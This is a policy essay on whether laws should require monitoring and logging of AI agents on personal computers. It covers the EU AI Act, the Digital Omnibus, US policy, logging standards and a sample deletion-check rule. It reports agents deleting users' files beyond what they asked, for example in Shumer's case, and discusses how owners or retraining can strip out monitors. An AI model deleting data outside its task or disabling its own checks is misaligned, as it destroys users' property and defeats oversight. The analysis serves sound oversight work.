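Zhang argued in February 2026 that Article 12 of the AI Act, on automatic logs, assumes a provider with central control of the log. In Zhang's view, no provider controls the log when people run agents on their own computers, and the user is provider, deployer and overseer at once. Zhang therefore proposed a "right to history", which would entitle people to a complete and verifiable record of everything an agent does on their hardware.

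The legal part of this argument goes too far. A log kept only on the user's laptop can satisfy the Act's logging rules. Someone who runs a commercial agent at home doesn't become its provider, because the company that sold it remains the provider. Zhang's description fits a person who builds an agent from downloaded parts, but the Act exempts purely personal use.

Zhang identifies a more serious problem with trust, which is that a user with full control of the computer can rewrite the log kept by PunkGo, Zhang's logging program. This hardly matters if the user only wants to know what an agent did to her own photographs, since she has no reason to alter the log. But if her agent breaks into another person's server, the victim can't rely on a log that the user could have rewritten. Preventing this requires protected hardware and copies of the log stored elsewhere, which is a lot to demand of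 every home computer.

Keeping a log seems to require a manageable amount of computing. PunkGo recorded about 400 actions a second, while Zhang expects a personal agent to perform hundreds or a few thousand a day. But PunkGo slows down as its log grows, and a test with 100,000 entries proved impractical. At 1,000 actions a day, a log would reach that size in just over three months, so PunkGo would need improvement before it could keep logs for long periods.

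A duty would therefore be hard to enforce against a determined owner who controls the log, but this doesn't explain why the law couldn't require commercial agents to keep a log for their users.

### Privacy, false alarms and open-weight models

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI while it runs. The basic technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. But the evidence comes from four vendors, and Ansari treats consumer hardware and open-weight models as gaps in the paper's coverage. The methods are also ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited means of evading them. This evidence supports monitoring by companies on their own servers much more than monitoring on a private laptop.

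Ansari also points out that checking every query intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking a training run does not. European courts and lawmakers have been wary of this kind of intrusion. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to keep records of nearly everyone's communications, because the interference with privacy went beyond what was strictly necessary. The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what their users transmit or store. Neither the ruling nor the Act directly covers a log that stays on its owner's laptop, but a law requiring every log to be sent to a company or an authority would probably face a serious challenge.

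False alarms are another reason for lawmakers to be cautious. When harmful sessions are rare, most of the alarms from even a fairly accurate detector are false, and a law should not put them on millions of screens. This objection is weaker for a fixed rule that covers a few dangerous actions, and the EU's official explanations show no sign that false alarms influenced its decisions.

No duty on developers could fully cover open-weight models. One participant in the NIST workshops called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". According to Ansari, someone who retrains a model can remove controls inside it, but controls in the surrounding platform can persist. If the law required a monitor in the weights, it would therefore be easy to remove. A check in the agent's software or the operating system is more likely to survive a change of model, although an owner may still be able to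 switch it off. These limits would make a duty incomplete, but they don't explain why companies that sell agents have no duty to monitor them.

### Why the EU loosened its monitoring rules

The EU's reasons are easier to trace because its institutions published them. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a programme to reduce regulation and make the EU more competitive. A March 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's research service links this programme to the Draghi report on competitiveness, which warned that excessive regulatory burdens could put European companies at a disadvantage.

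The Commission then consulted companies, public bodies and campaigners. It received 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025 and 513 to a further call that autumn. Respondents described late standards, missing guidance and delays in appointing national authorities. Several business representatives wanted later dates for the high-risk rules, while campaign groups and members of the public disputed the need for a delay. Small companies mainly asked for guidance, support and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

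In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal would remove the requirement for a standard post-market monitoring plan, a change the Commission presented as giving companies "more flexibility". It would also make the start of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of standards and other support. Both changes were part of a package meant to cut compliance costs.

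But the monitoring change can't have accounted for much of the estimated saving. The Commission expected companies to save €222.75 million from the change to staff training in AI, up to €204 million from the later dates, and €2.5 million from lighter rules for mid-sized companies. Two official documents give slightly different upper totals, €429.5 million and €433.2 million. That leaves about €0.25 million to €4 million for all the other changes, including the one to monitoring plans. Some benefits had no monetary estimate, but cost alone seems a weak reason for dropping the standard plan.

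The Commission didn't carry out a separate impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and said there were no policy options worth comparing. The Parliament's research service noted that some stakeholders disagreed, and that the Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment when it has a choice. Because the Commission compared no options, it didn't weigh a stronger monitoring duty against the lighter rules.

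Industry groups generally welcomed the proposal. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, asked for fixed starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the final law uses those dates. The Commission had already proposed them as the latest possible dates, so this doesn't prove that the group's lobbying succeeded. The consumer organisation BEUC opposed the delay and several other changes, but the briefing doesn't list the monitoring plan among its concerns.

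The documented reasons for the looser rules are therefore competitiveness, administrative burden and late preparation. These reasons concern duties the EU had already adopted for high-risk systems. They make a new duty on ordinary laptop agents look politically unlikely, but no institution recorded a decision against one.

### Why US federal policy stayed voluntary

US federal documents show a general preference for fewer obligations on AI companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but placed no comparable duty on the use of a finished model. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and days later signed another, titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation".

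Three months before the Action Plan, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to monitor their own high-impact AI. The administration thus required monitoring for government use but left private companies to decide for themselves. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 continued this approach.

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but a general duty on private companies would normally need an act of Congress, and Congress hasn't passed one. These documents explain the administration's broad policy but contain no specific reason for leaving AI on devices unmonitored, so any link to false alarms, privacy or technical difficulty is a guess.

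### Arguments for and against a duty

Supporters of a duty can argue that the market protects people badly. A buyer can't easily tell whether an agent checks dangerous commands, and a developer loses little when a customer's irreplaceable files are deleted. Most households also have nobody to monitor an agent for them. The best reply is that companies have reasons to act without a law. OpenAI, for example, announced extra safeguards after the deletions of July 2026. But by then people had already lost files, and the company's existing check had mostly been off. A duty could require such a check to be on by default.

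They can also argue that a duty would produce comparable evidence. Nobody knows how often agents damage files on private computers, because most cases become known only if the victim posts about them. A critic could reply that a study of volunteers would provide better data with less intrusion and without a law. That seems right, and such a study would also be a sensible first step towards a duty.

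Opponents can point out that a law might force companies to install poor detectors and keep them after better ones appear. According to one paper in the NIST review, standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring a result, such as "no deletion outside the assigned folder without confirmation", and leaving the method to technical standards. Companies would still have to update the check as agents found new ways to delete files.

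Another objection is that a compulsory monitor could do harm. It might collect private conversations, and a faulty update could disable many devices at once, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage. Supporters can answer that a monitor needn't run in the kernel or send its records anywhere. This answer is convincing for a monitor that only checks file deletions, but much less so for one that has to read every prompt to work out what the user wanted.

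These objections are strong against a broad duty to detect any abnormal behaviour, because no published test shows that a detector can do this on ordinary devices without too many false alarms. They are much weaker against a duty to check a short list of actions that are hard to undo.

### Who would have to comply, and for which agents?

No single party has everything that a good monitor needs.

| Party | What it could do | What it lacks |
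|---|---|---|
| Operating-system maker | Block file and network actions by any agent | The user's request, unless the agent supplies it |
| Agent developer | Compare a tool call with the request before the call runs | A reliable view of what scripts and other programs then do |
| Employer or other professional deployer | Specify which folders, accounts and recipients are allowed | Control over how the agent works |
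| Model developer | Check requests to a model on its own servers | Any view of a model that someone has downloaded |

The agent developer is the most natural choice for the main duty, because it designs the step where a model's text becomes an action. However, Gardhouse and colleagues warn against giving companies responsibilities without the technical access they need to fulfil them. A duty on agent developers would therefore work better alongside a duty on operating-system makers to let those developers observe and block their own agents' actions.

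Lawmakers also have to decide which agents to include. The AI Act covers agents mainly according to their intended use, so it can miss a file-tidying agent with access to a whole disk. California and New York base coverage on the developer and its most advanced models, which avoids classifying every use. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this misses capable agents from smaller companies, and they recommend paying more attention to an agent's tools and permissions. A law that followed this advice could cover any commercial agent that can delete files, send data or spend money. It would also need a lower limit. Participants in the NIST workshops asked when an AI feature becomes too minor a part of a product to need separate monitoring.

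### What should the record contain?

The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems, covers what a logging system should be able to do and how to structure the information about each event. Nannini and colleagues list it as a supporting standard for EU compliance, alongside prEN 18229-1, the draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the final version gives agent developers a common format, investigators could compare logs from different products.

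A logging standard can define how to record a deletion, but lawmakers still have to decide whether a company must record it, how soon anyone must react and who may read the entry. Standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

A complete log can still lack the information a court needs to answer a legal question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can establish a legal fact about particular events only if it connects each event to the relevant legal category, such as "personal data". The record must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as whether the agent had valid authority at that moment.

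For example, Shumer had given full access to the agent that deleted his files, so a log of commands and permissions would list every deletion as permitted. To show whether he had authorised the loss, the record would also need to identify the files as personal documents and link the command to the clean-up he had asked for.

Janssen gives a harder example with two agents at one company. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to traders, but the company must know whether information from the documents reached the traders. It can't tell this from a log of separate actions, even if the log can't be altered. The record has to trace the information from the first agent to the second, and that trace can disappear if an agent summarises the text or a person copies it from a screen.

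Janssen's argument is mainly logical. A planned experiment will give three groups of experts different versions of a record and test which questions they can answer. Each detail that makes a log better evidence can also reveal more about the user. For ordinary file deletions, a reasonable compromise might be to record the folder, the number of files, the permission in force and a reference to the user's request, and leave the full conversation in the agent's own history.

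### Performance, reports and the right to opt out

A law could set a maximum error rate for detectors, but someone would have to verify it. To be 95% confident that a detector flags no more than 0.1% of harmless sessions, a tester would need about 3,000 independent harmless sessions with no false alarms. The result would apply only to similar users and tasks, and an update could make it obsolete. It would be easier to test a function that blocks a short list of actions. A laboratory could give the agent 100 commands that delete files outside its assigned folder, including some that use scripts and linked folders, and count how many the function stops.

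Who receives the reports could decide whether the system is workable. Suppose one million laptops each run 20 agent sessions a day, and their monitors flag 5% of harmless sessions. They would produce about a million false alarms a day. If every alarm went to the EU's AI Office, each of its 125 employees would receive about 8,000 a day. Routine alarms should therefore go to the user or the employer, and an authority should receive only confirmed serious incidents. The law would also have to name that authority, because participants in the NIST workshops didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

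The Cyber Resilience Act will let users opt out of its security monitoring. The same choice makes sense for private users whose own files are at risk, but a law should distinguish between a person who switches off a monitor and an agent that does so on that person's behalf. An employer may need to prevent staff from switching off the monitor on a machine that holds customers' data. A private opt-out leaves other people exposed if the agent attacks them, but a compulsory monitor could do little to prevent that on a machine its owner fully controls.

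### One modest rule in two settings

The following rule is an illustration, not a proposal from any legislature. It would apply to companies that sell agents able to delete files:

- Before deleting anything outside a folder that the user or employer has assigned, the agent's software must pause and ask a person.
- The software must keep a local log of these requests and the answers for 30 days, in a place the agent can't change.
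- The company that sells the agent receives nothing from the log unless the user or employer sends it.
- A person may switch the check off, but the agent may not.

An employee asks the agent on a company laptop to clear out the temporary files in a project folder assigned by the employer. The agent gets a path wrong and tries to delete the employee's home directory. The software works out the command's real target, finds that it is outside the project folder, and displays the target and the number of files. The employee refuses, and nothing is lost. The employer can later see the request and the refusal in the log, but not the employee's conversation with the agent.

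If the agent instead writes a clean-up script, the command that starts the script may not show what it will delete. The software would have to check each deletion as the script runs, which requires help from the operating system. A duty on Apple, Microsoft and other system makers to provide access would matter here.

The rule would also interrupt some legitimate work. If an employee runs 20 sessions a day and 2% of them include a deletion outside the project folder, a prompt would appear about once every two and a half days. That seems tolerable, but the 2% is an assumption that a trial would have to check. The rule wouldn't catch a poisoned memory file, a confidential document sent to the wrong person or a bad deletion inside the project folder.

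Suppose someone at home downloads an open-weight model, runs it with Ollama and connects it to agent software written by volunteers. The rule doesn't bind any of them. The model's publisher didn't sell an agent, the volunteers didn't sell anything, and the user is a private individual. Ollama runs the model, but it doesn't necessarily have access to what the agent software does with the answers.

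Lawmakers could partly fill this gap by requiring operating systems to offer the same protection as a setting. The user would assign the agent a folder, and the system would hold any deletion that the agent, or a program it had started, attempted outside that folder. This would work with any model, but the user would have to turn it on and identify the agent. A job that the agent scheduled for later might escape the check, and a user with administrator rights could still change the log.

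If the user leaves the setting off and loses a folder of photographs, the user bears the loss under the law, having chosen the risk. If the user deliberately directs the agent at someone else's server, the rule does not protect the victim, who has to rely on their own defences and on the law against computer crime. But a company that packages the same open-weight model in an agent and sells it has to comply with the rule like any other seller.
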